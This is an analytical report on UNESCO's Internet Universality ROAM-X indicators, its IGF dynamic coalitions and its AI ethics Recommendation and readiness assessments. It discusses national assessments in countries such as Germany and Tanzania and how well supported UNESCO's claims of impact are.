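# UNESCO's Internet Universality Indicators and AI ethics work at the Internet Governance Forum

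## The forum, the ROAM principles and the first indicators, 2015 to 2019

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is an annual meeting, convened by the UN Secretary-General, where governments, companies, civil society groups, academics and engineers discuss public policy for the internet. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science, culture and communication, has used the forum to promote two of its instruments. One is a set of indicators that a country can use to assess its own internet. The other is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021, together with a questionnaire on how ready a country is to carry it out. Both are voluntary, and the forum has no power to impose either. The indicators came first and grew out of four principles that UNESCO's members endorsed in 2015.

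### What the forum is and what an agency can do there

The IGF came out of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN summit held in two parts, in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Governments there could not agree on who should control the internet's system of names and addresses, which ICANN, a private body in California, ran under contract with the United States government. Instead, in the Tunis Agenda of 18 November 2005, they asked the Secretary-General to convene a forum for policy dialogue that would be non-binding and have no oversight role. These limits were part of the compromise, because they let governments meet companies and activists on equal terms without the risk of a binding vote.

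The forum first met in the autumn of 2006. The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs runs its secretariat, and an advisory group drawn from all the stakeholder groups plans the programme. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025 Summary* (2025), more than 9,400 people registered for the twentieth meeting, in Lillestrøm, Norway; 3,435 of them came in person, and the programme had 262 sessions. Local organisers have also set up 177 national, regional and youth IGFs on the same model. Each global meeting ends with published "messages", which governments don't have to act on.

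An agency such as UNESCO can take part in this programme in several ways. It can propose a workshop, which competes with other proposals for a slot, or hold an open forum, where governments and international organisations present their own work. It can also hold an event on "Day 0", the day before the official opening, which organisations often use for launches. Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #191 High-Level Launch* (2024) describes UNESCO's presentation of its revised indicators at such an event in December 2024. Another option is to run a dynamic coalition, a voluntary group that works on one issue between the annual meetings, as UNESCO has done since 2020. Each of these gives the agency an audience of officials, regulators and researchers, some of whom may start projects in their own countries.

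UNESCO's claim to a role in internet policy rests on its constitution, which charges it with promoting "the free flow of ideas by word and image", and on the division of labour after WSIS. *Steering AI and Advanced ICTs for Knowledge Societies* (Hu, Neupane and colleagues, 2019) lists the subjects on which UNESCO leads the UN's follow-up to the summit: access to information, online learning, online science, cultural and linguistic diversity, media, and the ethics of the information society. Most of what people do on the internet involves at least one of these, so the mandate is wide, but UNESCO runs no networks, regulates no companies and has no means of enforcement.

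### Four principles

UNESCO introduced the idea of "Internet Universality" in 2013, and in the same year its General Conference, the assembly of its member states, ordered a study of internet issues with options for the members to consider. A conference in Paris in March 2015 discussed the results. UNESCO's *Outcome document* (2015) from that conference affirmed that the rights people have offline must also hold online. In June UNESCO presented the study and the document at EuroDIG, the European regional IGF, as EuroDIG's *Towards Internet universality* (2015) records, and in November the General Conference endorsed the concept and its four principles. Their initials spell ROAM:

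- **Rights.** The internet should rest on human rights, including free expression, access to information, association and privacy, and also social and cultural rights.
- **Openness.** Anyone should be able to build on the internet and use its resources. This covers technical standards and markets as well as published content and public data.
- **Accessibility to all.** A connection is only the beginning. People must also be able to afford it, find material in their own language and have the skills to use it.
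- **Multistakeholder participation.** Governments, companies, civil society, academics and engineers should all have a part in decisions about the internet.

Because principles this broad are hard to check, UNESCO hired a consortium in April 2017 to turn them into indicators, led by the Association for Progressive Communications, an international network of civil society groups. UNESCO (2018) reports in the final draft of the framework that a first consultation, on broad themes, drew 198 written contributions and included 26 events in 22 countries. The consortium then published a draft, which drew another 138 contributions and was presented at 15 more events. Two of these were IGF meetings in late 2017, the African one at Sharm El Sheikh and the global one in Geneva. The others included a journalism festival in Perugia and World Press Freedom Day in Accra. In May 2018 researchers in Brazil,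 Ecuador, Nigeria and Pakistan examined whether the evidence for each indicator was available, and between July and September teams in Brazil, Senegal and Thailand tested parts of the framework.

Modern Diplomacy's *UNESCO promotes Internet Universality indicators to advance SDGs at WSIS Forum 2018* (2018) reports two reservations raised at a consultation session in March 2018. Alison Gillwald, whose institute Research ICT Africa belonged to the consortium, said it was difficult to assume rights online in countries where people lack them offline. Ramiz Uddin, from a Bangladeshi government programme, asked UNESCO to keep the number of indicators manageable; the finished framework has 303.

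In November 2018 the council of the International Programme for the Development of Communication, UNESCO's intergovernmental body for media development, endorsed the indicators for voluntary use. UNESCO published them in April 2019. The IGF meetings had supplied comments and contacts, but the indicators' limited authority came from UNESCO's own governing bodies.

### How the framework is built

The framework is called ROAM-X because it has five categories, one for each ROAM principle and a fifth, X, for matters that cut across them: gender, children, sustainable development, trust and security, and the legal and ethical side of the internet. Each category is divided into themes, and each theme into questions. Each question has one or more indicators, which describe the evidence needed to answer it. A further group of contextual indicators, such as national income, literacy and electricity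 supply, helps readers interpret the rest. The numbers in the September 2018 draft are as follows.

| Category | Themes | Questions | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights | 6 | 30 | 55 |
| Openness | 5 | 26 | 57 |
| Accessibility to all | 6 | 27 | 70 |
| Multistakeholder participation | 3 | 10 | 21 |
| X (cross-cutting) | 5 | 31 | 79 |
| Contextual | – | – | 21 |
| Total | 25 | 124 | 303 |

The indicators are of three kinds. Quantitative indicators include the price of a basic broadband connection as a share of average monthly income. Institutional indicators concern whether a law or body exists, such as an independent data protection authority. Qualitative indicators are based on reports, interviews and informed judgement. UNESCO marked 109 indicators as a core set for teams without the money or staff to use the whole list.

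UNESCO designed the framework to produce no score, and advises against using it to compare countries. This makes it easier for governments to volunteer, since none can be ranked last. However, it also removes the pressure a league table would put on governments that would rather do nothing, and outsiders have no simple way to tell whether a country has improved.

Multistakeholder participation, the principle closest to how the IGF itself works, has the fewest indicators. One question is whether the country has a national IGF or something like it, and one indicator is the number of people from the country, per million inhabitants, who take part in global and regional IGFs. Only one indicator, in category X, covers artificial intelligence, and it is whether the country has a strategic forum for new information technologies, including AI.

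### One question worked through

Question C.2 in the Rights category is about blocking. Does the government block or filter the internet, or particular sites and services, on what grounds, and how openly? The question has four indicators, all of them in the core set:

- the legal framework for blocking and filtering, with its arrangements for transparency and oversight;
- evidence of actual blocking, from government and court decisions and other credible sources;
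- how often shutdowns or other restrictions on connectivity have occurred, of what kind and on what basis;
- the number and trend of content restrictions, domain-name takedowns and similar interventions over the past three years.

For evidence, UNESCO points researchers to official publications, court judgments, the country pages of the UN human rights office, reports by national human rights bodies, press and academic work, the transparency reports of online platforms, and well-placed informants. It also points them to international indices such as the press freedom ranking of Reporters Without Borders. The standard for judging this evidence is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which requires a restriction to have a basis in law and be necessary for a stated purpose such as public order. The UN's Human Rights Committee reads the article as also requiring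 proportionality.

Suppose a research team finds a telecommunications act with a clause allowing the minister to suspend service "in the public interest". Operators confirm that they cut mobile data for four days around the last election on the basis of a letter that no court reviewed and no one published. The first indicator would show a legal power without oversight, and the third would show a shutdown with a doubtful basis. There might be no data for the fourth because nobody keeps count. A sensible report would recommend that parliament narrow the clause and require a judge's approval, that the regulator publish every order with its grounds, and that operators disclose the orders they receive.

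The example is invented, but it reflects a real concern. Nanfuka, writing for CIPESA, an African internet policy group, recalls that speakers at the 2018 IGF linked internet shutdowns to the need for national assessments. Such assessments are difficult because the government that ordered the shutdown holds much of the evidence and usually has a seat on the board that oversees the study.

### The eight steps of a national assessment

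The Internet Governance Forum's page on UNESCO's coalition lists eight tasks for a national assessment. Moez Chakchouk, then UNESCO's assistant director-general for communication, had explained most of them to member states in a May 2019 talk, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Calls on Member States to Assess Internet Development in their Countries*.

1. The organisers set up a multistakeholder advisory board, with members from government, academia, the technical community, business, the media, civil society, ordinary users and UN agencies. The board oversees the research and is there to give it quality, legitimacy and transparency.
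2. They put together a research team. UNESCO's experience with its earlier media indicators favours small teams whose members have different backgrounds.
3. The team writes a research plan. Here it has to settle whether it can afford the full list or only the core indicators, and where the evidence might lie.
4. It gathers data from published statistics and reports, from requests to ministries and companies, and from interviews.
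5. It analyses the data, checking how reliable and recent the figures are and breaking them down by sex, age and locality where it can.
6. It writes a report with recommendations addressed to the various actors, government being only one of them.
7. The organisers hold a national validation workshop, at which stakeholders discuss the findings and recommendations.
8. Someone assesses the impact and monitors what follows.

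Chakchouk described the eighth step as one that "may" follow. Any proof of effect depends on this step, but by then the report is out and the research team has finished its main job. Data are the other weak point, because international data sets cover rich and middle-income countries better than the poorest, so assessments in the poorest have to rely more on qualitative judgement. Research ICT Africa's *UNESCO publishes internet universality framework* (2019) expressed the hope that the framework would push African governments to spend more on collecting data.

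Brazil was the first country to finish an assessment, in 2019. At the Berlin IGF on 25 November that year, UNESCO presented early results from the assessments still under way, according to The Communication Initiative's *UNESCO's Internet Universality Indicators*. Several countries there reported growing awareness of the gender gap in internet use and of the need for content in local languages. Xianhong Hu, who ran the project at UNESCO, concluded that assessments should begin with dialogue and build consensus through the advisory board.

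### ROAM applied to AI

Hu was also the lead author of the 2019 study *Steering AI and Advanced ICTs for Knowledge Societies*, in which UNESCO first used the four principles at length to examine AI. UNESCO had already held a debate on AI and human rights at the 2018 IGF, which met at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris. The study cites a decision of 21 November 2019, so it must have been finished only days before the Berlin meeting. Digital Watch's *UNESCO report entitled ‘Steering AI and Advanced ICTs for Knowledge Societies’* confirms that UNESCO launched it there.

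The Rights chapter covers speech, privacy, journalism and equality. It argues that automated moderation can remove incitement but also risks blocking legitimate speech, and that people whose posts are removed have poor means of appeal. It warns governments that making platforms liable for users' posts may encourage over-use of these systems. It considers consent-based privacy rules vital, but says they do not cover every harm and that protection varies greatly between countries. Bias can enter through a programmer's choice of what to predict and which features to use, or through data that leave people out. For example, a town that detects potholes from the jolts of drivers' phones will send repair crews to the districts with more cars and phones. The chapter also cites tests by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, in which systems that classify faces by gender were wrong about darker-skinned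 women up to 34.7 per cent of the time, and about lighter-skinned men at most 0.8 per cent. It recommends that companies assess the risks to human rights before releasing a system and monitor outcomes afterwards.

Under Openness, Hu and colleagues mostly argue for more open access, which UNESCO has long supported, because open data lower the barriers for newcomers. But they concede that someone who combines several public data sets can identify the people in them, that disclosure alone does not explain how an opaque system reached its decision, and that published methods help people who make faked videos or attack other systems. They consider three ways of restricting the release of research: a risk assessment before publication, access through a central provider that keeps the workings secret, and sharing within a circle of trusted organisations. They note that all three would confine knowledge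 to a few, and they leave the choice to wider consultation.

The argument on Access is that AI could widen the existing digital divide in four areas: research, education and skilled people, data, and connectivity and hardware. The United States and China together accounted for more than 70 per cent of the papers submitted to a leading AI conference in 2018. Skilled people move from poorer countries to richer ones and from universities to companies, which also hold the data. Open data repositories, cloud services and national support for research could narrow the gap.

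The case for multistakeholder governance begins with the observation that power over AI is spread among states, companies, engineers and others, so no single group can steer it. The study lists eleven qualities of a good process, from inclusive to timely. UNESCO's *Steering AI and Advanced ICTs for Knowledge Societies* (2019), a leaflet that previewed the study, includes national, regional and international internet governance forums among the places for multistakeholder discussion. Two further chapters of the study, on gender equality and on Africa, take the place of category X.

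Most of the study's examples come from countries advanced in AI, and the study states that it is not a global review. It offers options for action but no indicators of its own for measuring a country's AI, and it carries the usual notice that the opinions in it do not commit UNESCO. On 21 November, however, the General Conference decided that UNESCO should prepare an international instrument on the ethics of AI, in the form of a recommendation, and submit a draft to the member states at their next session, in 2021.

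## UNESCO's coalitions within the forum, 2020 to 2025

Before 2020, UNESCO presented the ROAM-X indicators at the IGF in sessions it had to arrange separately for each meeting. At the 2020 IGF, it launched the Dynamic Coalition on Internet Universality Indicators to continue the work between meetings. Another UNESCO programme added a coalition on measuring digital inclusion in 2024. The value of both coalitions depends on whether the people they reach assess the internet in their own countries, and whether those assessments lead to change.

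### The indicators coalition

In the founding text on the Internet Governance Forum's website, UNESCO describes the coalition as a space for promoting the ROAM principles and sharing experience with the indicators, so that more countries use them. UNESCO also wanted closer ties with the forum's advisory group, the national and regional IGFs and other dynamic coalitions. Countries that adopted the indicators would get webinars, training and advice at each of the eight steps of an assessment. The site lists thirteen coalition members.

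| Type | Members |
|---|---|
| Government | National commissions for UNESCO of Germany and Poland |
| Intergovernmental | Council of Europe; OECD |
| Civil society | Association for Progressive Communications; Missions Publiques |
| Academia | Cetic.br |
| Technical community | Internet Society; ICANN; E-Governance and Internet Governance Foundation for Africa |
| Media | Global Forum for Media Development; Leibniz Institute for Media Research |
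| Multistakeholder | Global Network Initiative |

The list includes no ministry or regulator, and no internet company under its own name. The two members classed as government are national commissions, which link UNESCO with institutions in their country. Some of the others had already worked on the indicators. The Association for Progressive Communications had led the drafting, and Cetic.br, a Brazilian centre for internet statistics, had helped with the 2018 tests, so their support is weak evidence that the framework appeals to anyone new.

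UNESCO runs the coalition. The only contact listed on the site is a UNESCO official, Tatevik Grigoryan, who took over as coordinator in 2022. When the coalition met at the 2023 IGF in Kyoto, UNESCO staff and consultants moderated the session in person and online, and wrote it up, according to IGF's *DC-IUI Advancing rights-based digital governance through ROAM-X* (2023).

### Promotion, training and research

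UNESCO reported 20 promotional sessions for 2021 in the IGF's *Dynamic Coalition on Internet Universality Indicators Annual report 2021* (2021). It said six were linked to the IGF but listed seven: two at the global meeting and one each at the West African, African, Namibian, Asia-Pacific and European meetings. Others took place at RightsCon, a digital rights conference, and at a congress of media researchers. At these outside events, UNESCO presented the coalition and asked people to join it.

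The total for 2022 was 18, eight of them linked to the IGF, according to the IGF's *Dynamic Coalition on Internet Universality Indicators Annual report 2022* (2022). This figure includes training, so the two years aren't exactly comparable. UNESCO taught the ROAM principles at a North African school of internet governance in December. It also held opening meetings for assessments in Cambodia, Côte d'Ivoire and the two Congos, and orientation meetings for Mongolia and Central Africa. These meetings probably did more for the indicators than another conference panel would have, since participants were about to use them or were considering it.

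Research was a distant third among the coalition's activities, and the coalition mainly circulated work that researchers did elsewhere. Its outputs for 2021 were a newsletter and the report on Germany, which a German team had written. Its outputs for 2022 were another newsletter and a web map showing each country's progress.

At the Kyoto session, UNESCO nevertheless credited the coalition with "a crucial role" in supporting more than 40 national assessments. UNESCO had mentioned assessments in 21 countries in the title of its launch announcement. It had therefore already counted roughly half of the 40 before the coalition existed, and the annual reports name no country that began an assessment because of the coalition.

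The forum's site has annual reports from the coalition for 2021, 2022 and 2024–2025, but none for 2023. IGF's *Dynamic Coalition Coordination Group (DCCG) Virtual Meeting #83* (2024) records that the forum's secretariat told coalitions in April 2024 that an annual report was the minimum requirement for a session at that year's meeting. The number of coalitions was growing, and the programme had limited room for them.

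The indicators coalition was still active in 2025. The *Internet Universality ROAM-X Indicators October 2025 Newsletter* (Canela De Souza Godoi, 2025) updated members on sessions at EuroDIG and the global IGF, a French edition of the framework, and new reports on Ethiopia, Bulgaria and five Pacific island states.

### What countries reported in Kyoto

UNESCO held a long Day 0 event at the 2023 IGF, where researchers from more than a dozen countries described their assessments, including, at UNESCO's request, "both the good and the bad". According to the captions in IGF's *Advancing digital inclusion and human-rights* (2023), Grigoryan counted 34 assessments under way and six published reports. Germany's report had been the fifth, in September 2021, so by this count UNESCO had published only one more in two years.

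The pandemic explains part of the delay, but researchers also blamed the process. María Fernanda Martínez, from the Argentine team, said that reports lose relevance while they wait for UNESCO's internal checks. Nepal adopted a cybersecurity policy during its assessment, and the finished text does not cover it, according to Santosh Sigdel, who worked on the study.

Sigdel had a more serious complaint about Nepal's advisory board, which the government and the regulator dominated. He said researchers cannot get the data without officials, but a board that officials control may end up "white washing" the state of the internet. Sadaf Khan, the lead researcher in Pakistan, reported intense pressure to reflect the government's position. In Cambodia, ministries and civil society groups had disagreed about human rights long before the assessment, and Pisal Chanty said UNESCO negotiated wording that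 both sides would accept. Negotiation may be the only way to get such a report published, but readers cannot know what the researchers would have written without it.

Khan suggested getting around this by borrowing from the UN's periodic reviews of human rights. The government would submit its own assessment, and others would write a shadow report. Namibia's study followed a different model, in which civil society proposed the study and then won the government's agreement.

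Almost everyone had trouble with missing data. In Paraguay, two state agencies measured connectivity by different methods and published different figures, and the team sometimes had to use numbers several years old. Good data can also be misleading. Mobile phone ownership is one indicator of the gender gap, but Khan said that many Pakistani women who use the internet have a male relative register the SIM card to avoid harassment. Simon Ellis, who advises research teams for UNESCO, recommended using statistics first, then documents such as civil society reports and court cases, then a focus group, then an interview with one well-placed person. If all of these fail, the team recommends that the data be collected.

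Alain Kiyindou, who had led research in five countries, said that few people knew the published reports existed. Another speaker told UNESCO to find a budget for carrying out the recommendations. Grigoryan answered that the assessments were voluntary and that UNESCO helped with money where it could. The speaker replied, "we can't forever be volunteers". UNESCO noted in its *Contribution to the 2022 report to the Commission of Science and Technology* (2023) that the African IGF of 2022 had called for follow-up.

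Kenya was the only country to have already repeated its assessment. Grace Githaiga reported that the country had a comprehensive legal framework for rights online but enforced it poorly, and that the pandemic and the August 2022 election had exposed repressive laws and growing disinformation. Her short summary did not compare these findings with the earlier ones, which could have shown whether the first assessment made any difference.

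The official takeaways in IGF's *Advancing digital inclusion and human rights* (2023) begin more positively, calling the indicators "a unique tool" and crediting multistakeholder participation with greater ownership.

### Germany's assessment and other claims of impact

Germany's assessment was the first in Europe, and the team took more care than most over whom it consulted. As Matthias Kettemann explained in Kyoto, the team chose an adviser for each category of indicators to tell it which groups to talk to. It then sent draft chapters to many people and asked whether it had missed anything. At a final meeting of the advisory board, one member played devil's advocate on each topic, and the researchers had to defend their text or revise it. This method protects well against the rosy picture that Sigdel feared, though it's easier to use in a country with plentiful data and a government that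 tolerates criticism.

The team presented its work to the Bundestag's committee on the digital agenda in June 2021, and UNESCO published the report in English and German that September. UNESCO wrote in the annual report for 2021 that parliament had discussed the recommendations "for their further action". In Kyoto, Grigoryan said that the coalition treaty, the programme Germany's governing parties agreed after the 2021 election, reflected topics from the assessment.

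UNESCO is the only source for that last claim. Grigoryan did not name the topics, and an overlap would be weak evidence because data protection, broadband and online hate speech were already matters of party politics in Germany. Better evidence would be a recommendation that appeared in the treaty but had been in no party's manifesto, or testimony from someone who negotiated the treaty. Kettemann said later in the same session that he was happy with the outcome, but he mentioned no law or programme that had changed. The assessment reached a parliamentary committee, which most such studies do not, but there is no evidence that it changed German policy.

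UNESCO's other claims are no better supported. The coalition's founding text already states that the "strong impact on policy improvement has been evident", but also describes the assessments as at an initial stage. The annual report for 2021 repeats the phrase. It also mentions digital laboratories in Senegal, Benin and Kenya, privacy in Uruguay, and gender equality in Brazil and Thailand, but as priorities for the following year.

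At the 2025 IGF, UNESCO claimed that the assessment in Argentina had informed the country's laws, according to the rather garbled captions in IGF's *ROAM-X Driving WSIS Implementation and Digital Cooperation* (2025). Two years earlier Martínez, who took part in the work, had given a more modest and more believable account. She said her team picked out data protection as the most pressing issue, met the people working on a bill and held a conference about the draft. An assessment could plausibly influence a law this way, but she did not say that the bill had passed or that its text had changed.

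### The digital inclusion coalition

The Information for All Programme, which UNESCO's members set up in 2001, works on subjects including access to information and digital skills. In February 2024 it founded the Dynamic Coalition on Measuring Digital Inclusion with the Global Digital Inclusion Partnership, which campaigns for wider and more affordable internet access. The coordinators are Sonia Jorge of the Partnership and Xianhong Hu of UNESCO, who previously ran the ROAM-X project. Members include the international library federation IFLA, a UN University institute, Cetic.br and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications.

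The coalition's purpose, according to IGF's *Dynamic Coalition on Measuring Digital Inclusion*, is to get governments to base their policies on sound data about who is left out, above all women and girls. The obstacles it lists, most of which a count of connections would miss, include the price of devices and data, unequal schooling, social norms that keep women offline, and fears about safety.

The coalition has no indicators of its own. At its public launch, a EuroDIG session in June 2024, it offered ROAM-X as one of several existing tools, and Grigoryan presented it. According to EuroDIG's *UNESCO IFAP Session* (2024), the others included Cetic.br's measure of "meaningful connectivity" in Brazil and the UN's survey of online government. UNESCO then had two coalitions promoting the same indicators. One covered a wider subject, while the other focused more on gender and offered a wider choice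 of methods.

From the start, one of the coalition's five objectives has been to understand new technologies, "particularly AI", and update measurement tools accordingly. Its work in practice has been more general. At the 2024 IGF it shared a session with the coalition on public access in libraries, much as the secretariat had been urging coalitions to do. According to IGF's *DC-PAL & DC-Digital Inclusion Transformative digital inclusion* (2024), speakers there called AI a double-edged sword that can spread false news and also help detect it. They also described digital skills training for rural women in India, Georgia and Iran. The Information for All Programme had supported these projects, so they are not evidence of what the coalition itself can do.

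Hu told a session at EuroDIG in May 2025 that the coalition had more than 60 members and had held a webinar on gender policy. The coalition launched a policy brief there on human rights and quantum technology, and discussed a draft on libraries written with IFLA. Shamira Ahmed, the brief's lead author, argued that quantum computers could defeat current encryption and expose private data, and that investment in them is concentrated in a few countries. The subject has some bearing on inclusion but little to do with counting people who are offline. Hu's list of the coalition's work, in the transcript published with EuroDIG's *Exploring Frontier technologies for harnessing digital public good and advancing Digital Inclusion* (2025), included no new way to measure digital exclusion or AI's effect on it.

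### The charge that the forum is only talk

Critics have long said that the IGF and its coalitions produce talk without results. The coalition on Core Internet Values, which defends principles such as openness and interoperability, responded at EuroDIG in May 2025. According to IGF's *Activity Report 2025* (2025), the coalition argued that the forum's discussions have had concrete outcomes because other bodies with the power to act took up policies that began there. The argument is reasonable for a forum that was never meant to make decisions. But the report names no policy that was taken up this way, so readers cannot tell whether the forum started an idea or only discussed one that was already being developed. The same doubt applies to the German assessment.

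In a submission to the UN's 2025 review of WSIS, the coalitions also argued that the forum is a year-round process, not a single annual event, according to CADE's *The IGF Dynamic Coalitions Coordination Group call for stronger recognition, accessibility*. UNESCO's training and country meetings support this, but they are evidence of activity and don't address the critics' complaint about results.

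At the coalitions' joint session in Lillestrøm in June 2025, Kjetil Kjernsmo, an audience member who spoke for no organisation, made a stronger version of the criticism. "The power of internet governance is not in this room," he said, adding that it lay chiefly with the big technology companies. He asked whether many separate decision-making centres would work better than a process that tries to bring everyone together. Digital Watch's *Dynamic Coalition Collaborative Session* (2025) records no agreed answer.

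Muhammad Shabbir, of the coalition on accessibility and disability, said that the coalitions had the power of the people, which nobody could take away. Wout de Natris, who works on security standards, wanted the coalitions to seek seats on the forum's advisory group so they would no longer be "an appendix on the side". Avri Doria, from the coalition of internet governance schools, preferred the freedom of staying outside the UN's rules. Grigoryan, for UNESCO, pointed out that 194 member states had endorsed multistakeholder participation. None of these replies deals with the companies. A seat on the advisory group would give a coalition more say over the IGF's programme, but wouldn't increase its influence over what platforms do with their users' data.

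## The AI ethics Recommendation and its readiness assessments, 2021 to 2026

UNESCO's General Conference adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence on 23 November 2021, two years after ordering a draft. This gave UNESCO a second instrument to promote at the IGF, along with a second kind of national study, the readiness assessment. The IGF has had a smaller part in this work than in promoting the ROAM-X indicators, because UNESCO has also run its own AI ethics conference since 2022.

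### What the Recommendation asks of governments

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) invites member states to apply its provisions "on a voluntary basis", through laws or other measures that fit their constitutions, and a government that ignores it breaks no treaty. The text has no single definition of AI because UNESCO expected any definition to go out of date. It covers systems that process information in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour, at every stage from research to dismantling.

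The Recommendation starts from four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusion, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles make these more concrete:

- use of AI in proportion to a legitimate aim, without causing harm
- safety from accidents and security against attack
- fair treatment without discrimination
- sustainability
- protection of privacy and personal data
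- oversight by people
- transparency, including explanations of how systems reach their results
- clear responsibility for what AI systems do
- public understanding of AI
- multistakeholder governance that adapts as the technology changes

Under the Recommendation's more specific provisions, governments and companies should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. People should make the final decision when the effects are hard to reverse or lives are at stake, and the law should not treat an AI system as a legal person. UNESCO accepts that principles can conflict, for example when explaining how a system works would expose private data. It leaves such conflicts to be settled case by case, within human rights law.

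The Recommendation then sets out what governments should do in eleven policy areas: ethical impact assessment, governance, data, international cooperation, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, the economy and labour, and health. Governments should, for instance, set aside public money for programmes that support women in technology, and make sure that people can tell when they are dealing with a machine and ask for a human instead. On safety, UNESCO wants international standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", but the Recommendation does not set those levels.

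Lee Sang-wook (이상욱, 2024), in *유네스코 「인공지능 윤리 권고」 이행을 위한 한국의 ‘준비도 평가’*, a brief for the Korean National Commission for UNESCO, calls the Recommendation the most comprehensive international document on AI ethics up to 2021. Lee, a philosopher at Hanyang University in Seoul, traces the readiness assessment to consultations on the draft Recommendation. Many governments agreed with its aims but said they lacked the money or administrative capacity to act on them, and some did not know how to turn its principles into policies that suited their own country.

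UNESCO responds to this problem in paragraph 49. It recognises that countries will start from different points, and promises a method that "interested Member States" can use to find out where they stand and another for assessing the ethical impact of AI technologies.

### How a readiness assessment works

UNESCO's secretariat drafted the readiness method with more than 20 outside experts and launched it in Prague on 13 December 2022. The *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) opens with five general questions, such as which ministry is responsible for AI and what makes regulation difficult. The rest of the questionnaire has five parts, which UNESCO calls dimensions.

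| Dimension | Main subjects | Example of a question or indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory | AI policy, data, procurement, redress, online speech | Can regulators or courts obtain information about how an AI system works? |
| Social and cultural | Inclusion, public trust, environment, health, culture | Are there data for training AI in the country's indigenous languages? |
| Scientific and educational | Research, talent, schools, universities | Publications on AI ethics per head |
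| Economic | Jobs, company spending, investment | Does the country have a strategy for AI's effect on the labour market? |
| Technical and infrastructural | Connectivity, standards, computing, statistics | Distance to the nearest data centre |

Some questions call for numbers, many of which UNESCO can fill in beforehand from international data sets. Others call for a description and links to the relevant documents. The question about a national AI strategy, for example, has ten follow-up questions, including whether the strategy covers ethics and human rights, who helped write it, whether it has a budget, and which body is carrying it out. If there is no strategy, the researchers describe other laws that affect AI.

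Almost every question about a law or policy has a follow-up about whether anyone has assessed how well it works. The researchers don't have to make that assessment themselves, so a country with well-drafted laws that nobody enforces could look better prepared than it is, unless the team uses its freedom to add such details. A few of the numerical indicators are also rough, such as the number per head of "Kaggle grandmasters", who are top-ranked competitors on a website for data science contests.

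UNESCO's field offices can adapt its model plan for an assessment to the country and the budget. A country either asks to take part or joins after consultation with a field office. UNESCO first seeks support from senior politicians, because the researchers will need the cooperation of ministries. It also sets up a national team that ideally includes a UNESCO specialist, the country's national commission for UNESCO, the ministry in charge of AI, other ministries, academics, civil society and business. A local consultant or research organisation coordinates the team and compiles its answers.

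The work begins publicly with a launch event, where UNESCO trains the team and everyone agrees on a timetable. Halfway through, a workshop can deal with missing data, with further help from the politicians if necessary. Towards the end, the team presents a draft to a wider audience and collects comments. UNESCO then publishes the final report on its website. The report describes where the country stands in each dimension and includes a roadmap, drawn up with the government, of the institutions and policies the country needs to build or improve. Countries can repeat the exercise later to measure their progress.

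UNESCO provides the method, the training and advice from its headquarters, while the government provides access and much of the information. UNESCO says it does not aim to rank countries, although it hopes they will share their experiences. The readiness assessments closely resemble the ROAM-X assessments and share the risk that officials will influence the research. Researchers in Nepal and Pakistan had complained of such influence on the ROAM-X studies, and UNESCO seeks high-level political backing for the readiness assessments before the research starts.

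The method measures a country's laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure. It has no question about the safety of any particular AI model, so a team could answer every question without anyone having tested the chatbots that people in the country use. The closest questions are whether certain uses require an impact assessment before deployment and whether the state has a special approval process for buying AI systems.

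UNESCO has a separate tool for individual systems, the Ethical Impact Assessment. Lee explains that it covers safety and security along with the other principles, and that a government can use it before or after a system's release. In a readiness assessment, UNESCO only introduces this tool at the concluding workshop, for the national team to consider adopting.

### Tanzania's report at the African IGF

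The AfIGF (2025) programme scheduled the launch of Tanzania's report for noon on 29 May 2025, the first day of the African IGF in Dar es Salaam. A UNESCO official was to moderate, and the speakers were to include two of the consultants who had worked on the assessment. The launch took place, and UNECA's *Tanzania hosts continental push for inclusive internet governance* (2025) lists it among the events of the three-day meeting, which the UN's Economic Commission for Africa convened with the African Union. Talk Africa also reported it as one of the highlights.

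According to UNESCO's *Tanzania Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025), members of a local network called the Tanzania AI Community drafted it, and more than 240 people took part in consultations in Dar es Salaam, Dodoma and Zanzibar. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a charity, gave financial support.

The team found that Tanzania had new data protection rules but few rules for AI. A personal data protection act had been in force since May 2023, with a commission to oversee it. In Zanzibar, however, the act applies only to matters that fall under the union with the mainland, and the law on access to information does not apply there. The national AI strategy was still a draft. Procurement law needed changes to deal with AI systems.

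In Tanzania, only 17 per cent of women had mobile internet access, compared with 35 per cent of men, and 60 per cent of Tanzanians lacked basic digital skills. Mobile broadband covered 83 per cent of the population by September 2023, but rural electricity was unreliable and the country had too few data centres and AI processors. Spending on research and development was about 0.5 per cent of national income. The country's strengths included university research on health and farming, and projects to collect language data in Kiswahili.

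The report recommends that Tanzania finish its strategy, set up a national AI council, decide who is liable when AI causes harm, and create an independent board to review high-risk uses. It also proposes facilities to test and certify AI systems for quality, safety and ethics. That proposal goes further on safety than anything in the questionnaire, so a national team can evidently raise the subject.

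The findings are useful, but some were already old at the launch, since UNESCO dates the national consultation to 2023, two years earlier. In one place the report also describes guidelines on AI in education as still being drafted, and in another as published in January 2025. Its summary is rather promotional, presenting Tanzania as a future regional centre for AI research despite the low spending and weak infrastructure the team found.

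UNESCO says that the Recommendation "explicitly" shaped the draft AI strategy, as did the African Union's 2024 strategy. This claim of influence is more specific than the one UNESCO made about the internet assessment in Germany, and it is plausible because the ministry could have used the text as a model. But the claim is about the Recommendation, not the readiness assessment. The assessment came out while the government was finishing the strategy, and only a comparison of the final strategy with the assessment's proposals would show whether the assessment made any difference.

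### Launches elsewhere and UNESCO's own forum

Tanzania was hosting the African IGF, so the meeting was a convenient place for the launch. Egypt launched its report at a national event instead. Benamara (2025), in *Egypt, UNESCO and EU Unveil Landmark AI Readiness Assessment Report*, reported the launch that September, and EU Neighbours South's *EU and Egypt Launch AI Readiness Report* (2025) notes that the European Union paid for the work. The communications minister, Amr Talaat, presented the report at an innovation centre in Giza, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt, UNESCO launch 2025 AI readiness report*. The report was not yet public, so outsiders could not check what the minister presented.

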